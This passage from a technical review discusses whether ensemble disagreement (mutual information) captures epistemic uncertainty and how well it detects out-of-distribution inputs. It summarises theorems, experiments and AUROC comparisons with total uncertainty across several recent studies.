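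Young trained ensembles of eight small networks and repeated the experiment ten times. The average estimate of the epistemic term fell from 0.231 nats after 10 training steps to 0.00035 after 30,000. The early value came from the random starting parameters, so it wasn't a better estimate of the true value than the later one. By the end, the ensemble had almost no epistemic uncertainty, as it would if the label were a flip of the fair coin.

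The members of an ordinary deep ensemble all train on one dataset rather than on fresh copies of the problem. In this example, that dataset contains one value of the bit and no labels from the neglected region, so predictions there don't affect the loss and training doesn't push them towards 50%. The theorem applies most directly to networks that train across many tasks, such as those that learn from simulated datasets how to predict labels in a new one. The members of an ordinary ensemble may also converge on familiar inputs with plenty of data, but the true epistemic term is usually small there too.

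An ordinary classifier can come closer to Young's setting if its training includes unfamiliar images. In an informal note, Andreas Kirsch (2021) asked what happens when the members of an ensemble each get better at recognising such images. Suppose every digit classifier learns to give each digit a probability of 10% when shown a picture of a shoe. Total uncertainty is then at its maximum of 2.303 nats, but the epistemic term is 0 because the networks agree, so a user who flags only inputs with a high epistemic term would miss the shoe.

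### When the data leave the answer open

Young's other theorem covers the case in which many parameter settings fit the training data perfectly. For example, suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its only training example has x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 and a target of 3. Gradient descent moves w₁ to 3 but never changes w₂, because w₂ has no effect on the prediction for that example. If the starting values of w₂ in an ensemble come from a normal distribution with standard deviation α, the trained networks still have those values. The variance of their predictions is therefore α² for an input with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, and 0 for an input with x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 0.

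With more parameters and examples, the variance at an input x is

α²‖P_N x‖²,

where P_N x is the part of x that no weighted sum of the training inputs can reproduce. A Bayesian whose prior for each parameter is a normal distribution with standard deviation τ would have a posterior variance of τ²‖P_N x‖². The ensemble's variance is therefore too large or too small by a factor of (α/τ)², and α is just a setting of the training program. Young checked the formula with 60 parameters, 20 training examples and ensembles of 256 models. The median error was 1.9% as α varied from about 0.03 to 10. With τ equal to 1, the ensemble's variance ranged from a thousandth of the correct value to a hundred times it.

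Young concludes that this disagreement reflects the training procedure, not epistemic uncertainty. For a Bayesian with that prior, however, the ensemble's variance is off by the same factor for every input, so it ranks inputs exactly as the correct posterior variance would. The error would make a fixed threshold unreliable but leave the AUROC unchanged. In 2018, Ian Osband, John Aslanides and Albin Cassirer had used the same mechanism to turn ensemble members into posterior samples, by drawing the starting parameters from the prior and regularizing training toward them.

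Ordinary deep ensembles meet these assumptions only loosely. The theorem assumes a linear regression model trained without weight decay until it fits noiseless labels perfectly. With weight decay, w₂ in the two-parameter example gradually shrinks to 0 in every network, so disagreement disappears even though the data still contain no information about w₂. Young expects real ensembles, with limited training and early stopping, to fall somewhere between the two theorems, but neither theorem can be used to determine where a particular ensemble falls.

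*Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss, 2024) studies a model closer to a neural network. Its hidden units compute random features of the input, and training adjusts only the weights that combine these features into an output. Those weights start at zero, so the models in an ensemble differ only in their random features. The paper proves that if each model has more features than training examples, the average prediction of infinitely many such models equals the prediction of a single infinitely wide model. The variance of their predictions is therefore the expected squared difference between one model's prediction and the infinitely wide model's.

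That is not obviously a kind of uncertainty about the world. It becomes one, up to scale, if the features follow a Gaussian distribution. With N training examples and D features, the variance is then

v(x) S / (D − N − 1),

where v(x) is the posterior variance of a matching Gaussian process and S depends on the fitted function but not on the input. The ensemble again ranks inputs correctly. With features like those in ordinary neural networks, the match can fail. In an experiment with 6 training points and 200 features, the variance of the ensemble and that of the Gaussian process differed substantially across the input range. So in realistic networks, even the ranking has no general guarantee.

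### Why disagreement shrinks as networks grow

In the formula for Gaussian features, increasing the number of features from 200 to 400 with 6 training examples roughly halves the variance, although the data and the posterior variance v(x) stay the same. Experiments with trained neural networks show a similar decline.

Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, expected the epistemic term to fall with more training data and to rise with more parameters, because a larger model can fit the same data in more ways. They tested this on networks with two hidden layers, varying the layer width and the number of training images. For each combination, they computed the epistemic term from an ensemble of 10 networks, and separately from 30 runs of one network with a dropout rate of 0.5.

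On MNIST, the epistemic term fell with more data, as expected, but it also fell as the networks grew. On CIFAR-10, it was low for large networks with little training data, where Fellaji and Pennerath had expected it to be highest. They named this region the "hole". The larger networks were no less accurate than the smaller ones, so overfitting doesn't easily explain it. In a separate experiment with 10 convolutional networks, the term rose with the number of CIFAR-10 training images up to about 1,000 and only then fell. For small training sets, it also failed to separate correct predictions from errors.

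The effect on OOD detection depended on the dataset. Fellaji and Pennerath tested the CIFAR-10 networks on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. Large networks with plenty of data did well, but the AUROC fell below 0.5 for large networks with little data and small networks with a lot of data, meaning the epistemic term tended to be higher for familiar images than for house numbers. At every size, networks trained on MNIST had a higher average epistemic term for pictures of clothing than for digits.

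More parameters don't necessarily mean more epistemic uncertainty. Researchers have known since the 1990s that a Bayesian network with suitably scaled priors approaches a Gaussian process as it gets wider. Its uncertainty should therefore level off, not collapse, so the hole still points to a problem with the approximations.

Kirsch proposes that a large network acts like an ensemble of smaller ones. Each layer adds up the outputs of many units, and this sum may average over sub-networks that would disagree if they predicted separately. An ensemble of large networks would then be an ensemble of ensembles, and most of the disagreement would be inside its members, where the epistemic term can't measure it.

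For explicit ensembles, the effect follows from an identity:

disagreement among all networks = disagreement between groups + average disagreement within groups.

Suppose two networks are certain of class A and two are certain of class B. Their epistemic term is 0.693 nats. If we pair each A network with a B network and average the predictions within each pair, both pairs give each class 50%. The epistemic term between the pairs is then 0, and all 0.693 nats come from disagreement within them. As random groups get larger, their average predictions approach the same value. If the networks differ only a little, averaging the predictions of M networks in each group divides the expected epistemic term between independent groups by about M.

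Kirsch tested this by regrouping 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10, with group sizes ranging from 1 network to 12. As the groups grew, the epistemic term for house numbers concentrated on smaller values, and OOD detection slowly got worse. Larger groups also meant fewer groups, which itself lowers the term, so this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of averaging. A separate test, in which models predicted a number after training on four points, kept the number of groups at 10, and the uncertainty still fell as the groups grew from 1 network to 64. Random forests, which average many decision trees, behaved the same way.

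Kirsch then looked for a similar decline in single networks of increasing width. Each ensemble had 10 members trained on MNIST, and the narrowest networks had 64 and 32 hidden units. The unfamiliar images came from Fashion-MNIST.

| Width relative to the smallest | Mean epistemic term, digits | Mean epistemic term, clothing | AUROC of the epistemic term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0397 | 0.228 | 0.824 |
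| 8 | 0.0182 | 0.162 | 0.842 |
| 32 | 0.0110 | 0.110 | 0.847 |
| 128 | 0.0096 | 0.110 | 0.848 |

Accuracy on digits stayed between 98% and 98.7%. The epistemic term fell by about three-quarters for digits and by half for clothing, so the ratio between the two averages doubled and the AUROC rose slightly. The term can therefore shrink sharply without becoming worse at ranking inputs. But a threshold chosen for the narrow networks would be too high for the wide ones.

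Kirsch looked for hidden disagreement in a single wide network by extracting 10 sub-networks whose weights differed from one another but still fitted the training data. The sub-networks' epistemic term came close to that of 10 separately trained networks. This is evidence that a wide network contains sub-networks that disagree, but it doesn't establish that the network's output is an average of them, because the search favoured sub-networks that differed. Kirsch accepts that the experiments fit the hypothesis without proving it.

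Kirsch also points to a theory in which training takes infinitely wide networks to the same function from any starting point. That is true if the networks' outputs start at zero, as in the models that Dern and colleagues studied. But in the theory, a very wide network behaves like a model that is linear in its parameters, so random initial outputs can remain after training wherever the data don't constrain them, as w₂ did in the two-parameter example. Width alone therefore doesn't guarantee that disagreement will vanish.

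Disagreement can also collapse in networks that aren't unusually large. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) reports such a collapse in standard networks for data that form a graph, such as road systems. Even when the inputs shifted and errors grew, the members made such similar predictions that the ensemble reduced the log loss by less than 3%.

A decline in disagreement might be reasonable if larger networks also have less left to learn. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared the two trends in six families of language models. They split a model's avoidable loss into the spread among ensemble members, which averaging removes, and the error that all the members share, which remains. With ten times as many parameters, the spread fell by 17% to 37%, depending on the family, but the shared error fell faster, by 32% to 53%. On these figures, disagreement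 makes up a growing share of the avoidable loss, even as it shrinks. The size of that share depends on an uncertain estimate of the loss that no model could avoid. Disagreement can't reveal the shared error, and any doubt that all the members share counts towards the aleatoric term.

### Combinations that a few networks cannot produce

Christensen and colleagues offer an explanation based on arithmetic, not training. With a small number of models, some combinations of the aleatoric and epistemic terms are impossible. When five models choose between two classes and each is certain, the aleatoric term is 0. The models can then split only 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2, so the epistemic term must be 0, 0.500 or 0.673 nats. Any value in between requires at least one model to be less than certain, which raises the aleatoric term.

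Suppose four of the five models are certain of class A, and the fifth gives class B a probability of 1%. The fifth model's entropy is 0.0560 nats, so the aleatoric term is a fifth of that, or 0.0112. The averaged prediction gives B a probability of 0.2%, which has an entropy of 0.0144. The epistemic term is the difference, 0.0032. More than three-quarters of the total uncertainty therefore counts as aleatoric, even though only one model is uncertain.

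| Probability the fifth model gives to B | Aleatoric term | Epistemic term | Epistemic share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.0016 | 0.0003 | 17% |
| 1% | 0.0112 | 0.0032 | 22% |
| 10% | 0.0650 | 0.0330 | 34% |
| 37% | 0.132 | 0.132 | 50% |
| 100% | 0 | 0.500 | 100% |

With 500 models, the same averaged prediction could come from 499 that assign probability 1 to A and one that assigns probability 1 to B. The aleatoric term would then be 0 and the epistemic term 0.0144. Five models can't represent an outcome that only one model in 500 predicts, except as a small probability in one model's prediction.

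For two classes, Christensen and colleagues prove that the lowest possible aleatoric term for a given total comes from an arrangement like this one, in which at most one model is uncertain. So if five models have a total uncertainty below about 0.26 nats, the aleatoric term must be larger than the epistemic term, whatever the source of the uncertainty. For more than two classes, the result is a conjecture that agrees with their simulations and trained networks. The combinations of total and aleatoric uncertainty that the result rules out all have an aleatoric term below log 2 divided by the number of models, which is 0.139 nats for five models and 0.069 for ten.

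Larger networks tend to make more confident predictions, which have low total uncertainty. The epistemic part can't exceed that total, so it must be low too. Christensen and colleagues consider this one cause of the collapse but not the only one. It can't explain a decline among inputs with high total uncertainty, where the limit is much looser.

The experiments used deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout with four sizes of EfficientNet, a family of image classifiers, ranging from about 4 million to 41 million parameters. The networks trained on seven of the ten classes in CIFAR-10 or MNIST, and the remaining three (horses, ships and trucks for CIFAR-10) served as OOD inputs. As the networks grew, both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty fell, and the epistemic share of the total dropped to about 20%. Even so, accuracy and OOD detection improved.

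Adding networks of the same size improved OOD detection with either term and raised the epistemic share. Small ensembles underestimate the epistemic term, which explains part of its increase. After the jackknife correction, the average epistemic term stayed mostly flat once there were at least as many networks as classes.

In the comparison of network sizes, the aleatoric term often detected the unfamiliar classes better than the epistemic term, which is the opposite of what the usual interpretation predicts. The arithmetic may be part of the reason, because the two terms tend to rise together when predictions are confident, as in the first four rows of the table. But that doesn't explain why the aleatoric term did better.

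## How well does the epistemic term detect unfamiliar inputs in experiments?

The epistemic term is usually much better than chance at ranking unfamiliar images above familiar ones, but total uncertainty often does as well or better. In recent experiments, the AUROC of mutual information ranged from about 0.7 to almost 1. AUROC depended more on the choice of images and networks than on the choice of score.

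### The standard test

Most of the evidence comes from one kind of test:

1. Train the models on one dataset, such as CIFAR-10.
2. Take test images from that dataset, which the models haven't seen, and mix them with images from another dataset, such as the house numbers in SVHN.
3. Compute the score for every image. This doesn't require any labels.
4. Report the AUROC for ranking the house numbers above the CIFAR-10 images.

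In *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025) show that detection results vary greatly with the choice of unfamiliar images. They tested a classifier for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, using dropout to obtain different models. For the same classifier, the AUROC of mutual information was 0.969 on images of house numbers but 0.711 on ImageNet-O, a set of images of objects from other classes, chosen because they fool classifiers. They therefore warn that the AUROC depends on both the quality of the score and the kind of unfamiliarity in the test.

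The AUROC also doesn't show how well a measure works at a particular threshold. *Logit Disagreement* (Raina, 2025) trained networks on MNIST digits and tested them on pictures of clothing. The AUROCs were close, at 0.958 for mutual information and 0.988 for total uncertainty. But with each threshold set to flag 5% of the digits, mutual information missed 29% of the clothing and total uncertainty missed 6%.

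The AUROC also doesn't depend on how common unfamiliar inputs are, but the usefulness of a warning does. Raina used 5,000 digits and 5,000 pictures of clothing, so 93% of the images that mutual information flagged at that threshold were clothing. If only 100 of 100,000 images were clothing, the same threshold would flag about 71 of them, along with 4,995 digits, and only 1.4% of the warnings would be correct. Total uncertainty would catch 94 of the 100 with the same number of false alarms, so fewer than 2% of its warnings would be correct.

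### Manipulated images and confident mistakes

An early argument for preferring mutual information to total uncertainty (entropy) came from work on adversarial examples, images altered slightly so that a network confidently gives them the wrong label. In *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, Smith and Gal (2018) hypothesized that such images lie away from natural ones, where the training data barely constrain the network. Both measures should be high there, but total uncertainty is also high for a digit that could be a 1 or a 7, so a detector based on it would wrongly flag ordinary ambiguous images.

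To test this difference, Smith and Gal blended 3,000 random pairs of digits from different classes in two ways. The first averaged their pixels, which superimposes one digit on the other and gives an image that looks unlike anything in the training data. The second averaged their codes from an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a short code and reconstructs the image from it. Decoding the averaged code gives a plausible but ambiguous digit. Total uncertainty was high for both kinds of blend, while mutual information was high mainly for the superimposed digits.

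Smith and Gal also tried a more realistic task, distinguishing photographs of cats and dogs. The detector had to pick out altered photographs from a mixture that also contained ordinary ones and copies with random noise added. Across six sets of altered photographs, mutual information had an AUROC between 0.53 and 0.73, with 20 dropout runs per image. The same network's total uncertainty had an AUROC between 0.05 and 0.48, which is worse than chance. They concluded that many of the natural photographs were ambiguous to the network, and that it classified the altered ones more confidently.

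This is weaker evidence for mutual information than it seems. Reversing the ranking turns an AUROC of 0.05 into 0.95, so in some of these tests unusually low total uncertainty was a much better warning sign than high mutual information. However, nobody would know to reverse the score without having seen such images, and the reversed score would fail for clothing or house numbers. Mutual information did tend to be higher for unfamiliar images, though it was not a strong detector.

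Smith and Gal then looked for places where dropout gave false confidence. They trained an autoencoder that compressed each image to two numbers, so they could map the images it could produce and shade each point by its mutual information. The score was low near the training digits and often rose further away, as it should. However, the map also had "holes" far from any digit, where the decoded images were nonsense but the dropout network was confident and, for example, classified one shapeless image as a 2.

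They thought this happened because dropout explores the posterior only around a single solution. Some of the holes filled in when they pooled the runs of several dropout networks trained from different random starting parameters. They cautioned that such a pool represents the posterior well only if the posterior has many peaks of roughly equal probability and training reaches each about equally often.

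### Mutual information against other epistemic measures

Hofman and colleagues provide the most favourable recent results. They compared three epistemic measures, each derived from a different scoring rule. The logarithmic rule gives mutual information, and squared error gives the variance of the predicted probabilities, summed over classes. The third rule, zero-one loss, counts only whether the top label is right. It gives

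E[max p_k − p_top],

where p_k is one model's probability for class k and p_top is that model's probability for the class that ranks first in the averaged prediction. This is how much the expected accuracy would rise if the forecaster learned which model was right. It is 0 whenever all the models rank the same class first. For two models that predict (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4), mutual information is 0.063, the summed variance is 0.045 and the zero-one measure is 0.

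The main test used ResNet-18 networks, a standard type of image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10. Three methods provided the different models: dropout, a Laplace approximation and an ensemble of five networks. The unfamiliar images came from SVHN, Places365 (photographs of scenes) and CIFAR-100, a companion to CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. Mutual information had the highest AUROC in all nine combinations of method and dataset, averaged over three runs. With the ensemble, its AUROC was 0.860 for CIFAR-100, 0.856 for Places365 and 0.872 for SVHN.

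The epistemic term outperformed the variance by only 0.004 to 0.013, and the zero-one measure by 0.037 to 0.134. The zero-one measure can't separate familiar from unfamiliar images when the models agree on the top class, because all of those images score 0.

Mutual information outperformed the variance by much more in some tests of classifiers with more classes. With the ImageNet classifier and dropout, mutual information had an AUROC of 0.969 for house numbers, while the variance had 0.580. Hofman and colleagues suggest that mutual information does well because the logarithmic rule penalizes overconfidence. Mutual information also gives more weight than the variance does to disagreement about unlikely classes, and a classifier with 1,000 classes has many of them.

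However, their tables for unfamiliar images don't include total uncertainty or the aleatoric term. The results are evidence that mutual information is the best of these three measures of disagreement, but they don't show whether disagreement is the best thing to measure.

The ranking was different on other tasks. In selective prediction, the model declines to answer when it is too uncertain. Hofman and colleagues prove that it is best to reject inputs in order of expected loss. If the posterior is accurate, expected loss equals total uncertainty under the scoring rule that defines the loss. They tested this with a random forest that predicts the type of forest cover on a piece of land. The error rate, averaged over all levels of rejection, was 0.204 with the zero-one version of total uncertainty, 0.225 with the aleatoric version, 0.233 with the epistemic version and 0.276 with mutual information.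 On a second dataset, of poker hands, zero-one total uncertainty was again best, at 0.156, compared with 0.224 for mutual information.

In active learning, the zero-one epistemic measure made the best use of labels on the datasets tested, which included handwritten digits and medical images. The proposed explanation is that a label helps accuracy most when plausible models disagree about the top class, while mutual information also responds to differences in confidence that don't change the top class.

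*On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues, 2024) compared mutual information with total uncertainty for choosing which inputs to label, but did not test the zero-one measure. The two did equally well on MNIST. On Fashion-MNIST, total uncertainty and the aleatoric term both led to more accurate networks than mutual information, which was no better than random selection. This is a poor result for BALD on its original task, although it comes from small networks and ensembles of five.

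### Mutual information against total uncertainty

Several studies have made the comparison missing from the tables of Hofman and colleagues. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (Turkoglu, Mühlematter and colleagues, 2026) makes it while testing a substitute for a deep ensemble that has only about 1% more parameters than a single network. A weight matrix can be broken down into a set of directions and a strength for each direction, called a singular value. The method keeps the directions of a pretrained network fixed and trains a separate set of singular values for each member of the ensemble. Each member also gets its own bias terms and final layer.

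Turkoglu and colleagues trained ensembles of four members on CIFAR-100 and used CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar data. For an ordinary deep ensemble, mutual information had an AUROC of 0.825 and total uncertainty had 0.819. For the singular value ensemble, mutual information had 0.827 and total uncertainty had 0.839. They describe mutual information as the more informative score for unfamiliar inputs, but it had the higher AUROC for only one of the two ensembles. All four figures come from a single run, so the differences may be partly noise.

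In this experiment, the size of the score depended heavily on the type of ensemble. The deep ensemble's average mutual information was 0.110 nats for familiar images and 0.354 for unfamiliar ones, compared with 0.007 and 0.026 for the singular value ensemble. The two ensembles ranked images almost equally well, but a threshold chosen for one would be useless for the other. The score also depends on how far apart the members start. In a test on photographs of flowers, raising the initial random change in the strengths from about 1% to 10% increased the average mutual information from 0.039 to 0.106, while accuracy fell from 95% to 76%. When the members started out identical, mutual information was 0.

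Raina's results are less favourable to mutual information. The networks used mean-field variational inference, which gives each weight its own normal distribution and treats the weights as independent. Raina sampled 500 models from each fitted distribution. One network was trained on MNIST and tested on images of clothing, handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, old Japanese characters and printed letters. The other was trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on images of house numbers, CIFAR-100, scenes and textures. Total uncertainty had a higher AUROC than mutual information in seven of the eight tests, and the scores were practically equal in the test with Japanese characters.

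Raina suspected that the problem lay in converting a network's raw scores, or logits, into probabilities, which can shrink large differences between logits to tiny differences between probabilities. Suppose two networks both give the second of two classes a logit of 0, but one gives the first class a logit of 10 and the other gives it 30. Both networks then assign the first class a probability above 99.99%, so the mutual information is only about 0.00002 nats.

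The proposed replacement compares the logits directly. It takes each model's logit for the predicted class, z_m, and replaces any negative value with a tiny positive number. It then computes

D = 1 / Σ w_m², with w_m = z_m / Σ z,

where both sums run over the sampled models. D equals the number of models if all the logits are the same, and falls towards 1 if one of them dominates, so a low value indicates an unfamiliar input. For logits of 10 and 30, the weights are 0.25 and 0.75 and D is 1.6, compared with 2 for equal logits.

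By AUROC, the logit score beat mutual information in seven of the eight tests and tied with it in the CIFAR-100 test. It beat total uncertainty in four tests and did worse in the other four. The improvement over mutual information was often larger at a fixed threshold than in the AUROC. In the CIFAR-100 test, both scores had an AUROC of 0.898, but when each flagged 5% of the familiar images, mutual information missed 54% of the unfamiliar ones and the logit score missed 44%.

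However, logit disagreement differs from the epistemic term in more than precision. Adding the same constant to all of a network's logits changes the weights in Raina's formula but leaves every probability unchanged, so the score depends partly on something that doesn't affect the predictions. That may make it useful for detection, but it doesn't measure how much one would learn about the model from a label.

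Schweighofer and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, using ensembles of ten ResNet-18 networks. They trained separate ensembles on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN (images of house numbers) and Tiny-ImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet). They tested each ensemble on the other three datasets and on LSUN, a collection of scene images, which makes 16 pairings. On average, total uncertainty and the aleatoric term detected unfamiliar inputs better than every epistemic measure, including mutual information and the pairwise and reverse measures. An epistemic measure came first in only one pairing, with Tiny-ImageNet as the familiar data and SVHN as the unfamiliar data. Two other types of network gave consistent results.

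The two best scores were total uncertainty and the average cross-entropy between pairs of models, which equals total uncertainty plus the reverse mutual information. So disagreement may still help detection when added to total uncertainty, even if it does worse alone.

Kotelevskii and Panov (2024), in *Predictive Uncertainty Quantification via Risk Decompositions for Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, reached a similar conclusion with ensembles of 20 networks. When the unfamiliar images were unblurred and came from a different dataset, aleatoric scores did best every time. But epistemic scores did best when the unfamiliar images were blurred versions of the familiar ones. With CIFAR-10, they had an AUROC of 0.878, compared with 0.859 for total uncertainty and 0.844 for aleatoric scores. With CIFAR-100, the figures were 0.776, 0.742 and 0.714.

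The epistemic figure averages mutual information with the reverse and pairwise measures and with their counterparts under other scoring rules. The aleatoric figure averages the aleatoric term with total uncertainty, because Kotelevskii and Panov treat both as possible estimates of the loss that no model can avoid. The close match between their aleatoric and total figures is therefore unsurprising.

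The table puts the main results side by side. Schweighofer and colleagues are missing because they present their AUROCs as plots.

| Familiar data, unfamiliar data | Models | Source | Mutual information | Total uncertainty | Other score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 5 networks | Hofman and colleagues | 0.860 | not reported | 0.852 (variance) |
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 5 networks | Hofman and colleagues | 0.872 | not reported | 0.868 (variance) |
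| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 4 networks | Turkoglu and colleagues | 0.825 | 0.819 | not reported |
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | singular value ensemble of 4 | Turkoglu and colleagues | 0.827 | 0.839 | not reported |
| MNIST, clothing | mean-field variational | Raina | 0.958 | 0.988 | 0.981 (logits) |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | mean-field variational | Raina | 0.898 | 0.903 | 0.898 (logits) |
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | mean-field variational | Raina | 0.948 | 0.967 | 0.968 (logits) |
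| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 20 networks | Kotelevskii and Panov | 0.901 (epistemic average) | 0.909 | 0.911 (aleatoric average) |
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 20 networks | Kotelevskii and Panov | 0.933 (epistemic average) | 0.944 | 0.945 (aleatoric average) |
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 20 networks | Kotelevskii and Panov | 0.727 (epistemic average) | 0.793 | 0.794 (aleatoric average) |
| CIFAR-100, SVHN | 20 networks | Kotelevskii and Panov | 0.740 (epistemic average) | 0.846 | 0.849 (aleatoric average) |

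Only figures in the same row can be compared safely. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and SVHN as the unfamiliar data, for example, the epistemic figure ranges from 0.872 to 0.948 across the three sources, which is a larger difference than any between scores within any one of those rows.

### Why the results seem to conflict

Much of the conflict between these results arises because the studies make different comparisons. Hofman and colleagues found that mutual information outperformed two other measures of disagreement, while Raina, Schweighofer and colleagues, and Kotelevskii and Panov mostly found that epistemic scores did worse than total uncertainty. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, who ran a large benchmark on ImageNet in 2024, also suggest that different tasks need different scores.

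Results also depend on how researchers obtain their models. When Turkoglu and colleagues changed only the type of ensemble, the order of mutual information and total uncertainty reversed. In the main test by Hofman and colleagues, the AUROC of mutual information for house numbers was 0.835 with dropout and 0.872 with an ensemble, a larger difference than that between mutual information and the variance. Raina's finding may be partly due to the mean-field approximation, but Schweighofer and colleagues found the same pattern with deep ensembles, so a crude approximation can't fully explain it.

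The type of unfamiliar image also matters. In two sets of tests, the epistemic term fell further behind total uncertainty on images that were less like the training data. In Raina's tests with CIFAR-10, total uncertainty led by 0.005 for the similar images of CIFAR-100 and by 0.019 for house numbers. In Kotelevskii and Panov's tests with CIFAR-100, it led by 0.066 for CIFAR-10 and by 0.106 for house numbers. The example of the shoe and the digits would suggest the opposite. A plainly unfamiliar image should produce the most disagreement, so the epistemic term should do best on far OOD inputs. The pattern isn't reliable, though, because the one pairing in which Schweighofer and colleagues found an epistemic measure ahead was also a far one.

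Epistemic scores do better more consistently when an image is degraded but still shows a familiar object. Schweighofer and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 networks on images with 15 kinds of corruption, each at five levels of severity. Epistemic measures detected corruption better than total uncertainty or the aleatoric term at intermediate levels, and about equally well at the highest level. This agrees with Kotelevskii and Panov's results for blurred images.

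Kotelevskii and Panov explain the pattern by whether the image belongs to one of the classes the model was trained on. A blurred photo of a dog still shows a dog, so a classifier of cats and dogs can give it a meaningful prediction. A pigeon has no correct probabilities for "cat" and "dog", so an estimate of how far the models are from those probabilities is meaningless. This explanation is incomplete, because the aleatoric term has no correct value for a pigeon either, but aleatoric scores did well. It also doesn't fit one of their own results. Blurred CIFAR-100 images mostly don't belong to any CIFAR-10 class, but for a network trained on CIFAR-10, the epistemic scores detected them slightly better than the other scores did, with an AUROC of 0.957 against 0.954 for total uncertainty.

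The amount of ambiguity in the familiar data could explain many of the results more simply. If nearly all the familiar images are clear, their aleatoric term is low, and a high value is a sign that something is wrong with the image. Subtracting the aleatoric term from the total uncertainty then discards useful information. If many of the familiar images are ambiguous, subtracting it removes a source of false alarms.

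The following invented values show how the better score can change:

| Image | Aleatoric term | Epistemic term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| familiar and clear | 0.02 | 0.020 | 0.040 |
| familiar but ambiguous | 0.65 | 0.015 | 0.665 |
| unfamiliar, networks disagree | 0.30 | 0.200 | 0.500 |
| unfamiliar, networks agree but are unsure | 0.40 | 0.010 | 0.410 |

Suppose the networks disagree about three-quarters of the unfamiliar images and agree about the rest. If all the familiar images are clear, total uncertainty ranks every unfamiliar image above every familiar one and has an AUROC of 1. The epistemic term has an AUROC of 0.75, because it ranks the unfamiliar images that the networks agree about below the familiar images. If half the familiar images are ambiguous, the AUROC of total uncertainty falls to 0.5, while that of the epistemic term stays at 0.75.

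The standard benchmarks are close to the first case. Kotelevskii and Panov note that CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain little aleatoric uncertainty, and Schweighofer and colleagues suggest low noise as a possible reason for the aleatoric term's success. Smith and Gal attribute entropy's failure on photographs of cats and dogs to ambiguous natural images, so those photographs may be closer to the second case. Raina cites Dirty-MNIST, which contains deliberately ambiguous digits, as a reason to expect mutual information to have an advantage, but tested only on ordinary digits and photographs. The benchmark results may therefore understate the value of the epistemic term for a hospital that receives many smudged digits. In the invented example, though, removing the smudges would not raise the epistemic term's AUROC above 0.75, because the networks agree on a quarter of the unfamiliar images.

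## Why can networks agree on an input unlike their training data?

Networks can agree on an unfamiliar input because they are trained only to distinguish the known classes. If they all rely on the same features and an unfamiliar input has those features, every network assigns it the same label with high confidence, and the epistemic term is close to 0.

Many researchers still expect the term to be high for unfamiliar inputs. *probly* (2026) notes that researchers most commonly use OOD detection as a proxy for the quality of epistemic uncertainty and calls an input from an unseen distribution "the prototypical case of ignorance".

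### Which label, or which source?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that this expectation confuses uncertainty about an input's label with uncertainty about its source. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A classifier trains only on familiar inputs, and its loss depends only on how well it separates their classes.
2. Training therefore gives it no reason to learn what distinguishes familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, unless the same features also help to separate the classes.
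3. Its probabilities cover only the known labels, so any uncertainty computed from them is about which known label applies.
4. A familiar input can be hard to label, and an unfamiliar one can be easy to label.
5. A score based on label uncertainty will therefore make mistakes that a better formula can't remove.

In their simplest example, they trained a small network to tell cars from trucks in CIFAR-10 and then showed it dogs. The network confidently classified many of the dogs as trucks, and its confidence had almost the same distribution as it did for real trucks. Training only required the network to separate cars from trucks, so it never had to learn how dogs differ from trucks.

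This experiment used a single network, so it doesn't show whether several networks would agree about the dogs. Suppose all the trucks in the training set are tall and white, and all the cars are low and dark. A network can separate them by height or by colour. If every network uses height, they all classify a tall, dark dog as a truck, and the epistemic term is 0. If half of them use colour instead, that half classifies the dog as a car, and the term can reach 0.693 nats.

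The argument therefore shows only that networks aren't guaranteed to disagree on unfamiliar inputs. Hofman and colleagues cite this argument, but mutual information performed best in their own comparison of epistemic measures on CIFAR-10.

### Ambiguous photographs and confident stripes

Li and colleagues looked for both kinds of mistake in classifiers trained on the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so more than one label is correct. The classifiers were much more uncertain about these multi-label photographs than about other familiar ones. The AUROC for separating the multi-label photographs from ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs from classes outside those 1,000, was only about 0.6.

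The classifiers made the opposite mistake on pictures of striped patterns, which belong to none of the 1,000 classes. They were about as confident on the stripes as on familiar photographs, and every score did about as well as chance. Li and colleagues also tested 14 networks on three sets of unfamiliar images, with each threshold set to accept 95% of the familiar images. A detector based on the highest class probability missed 66.5% of the unfamiliar images on average. Even a very large network pretrained on internet-scale data missed 56% of the images in ImageNet-OOD.

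All these scores come from single networks. Subtracting the aleatoric term is meant to prevent the first of the two mistakes, but it can't prevent the second. An ensemble helps with the stripes only if its members confidently predict different classes.

### Does more training data make the score worse?

Li and colleagues also argue that epistemic uncertainty can't be what distinguishes unfamiliar inputs. With unlimited training data, the posterior would settle on a single model and epistemic uncertainty would disappear for every input, but unfamiliar inputs would still exist. They add that Bayesian methods and ensembles get worse at detecting such inputs as the training set grows.

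To illustrate this, they took the features of a network trained on ImageNet and trained only a new final layer to recognise airplanes, dogs and trucks. A Laplace approximation gave a normal distribution over that layer's parameters. As the training set grew, this distribution narrowed and detection of unfamiliar inputs got worse, until it was close to what a single best-fitting layer achieved.

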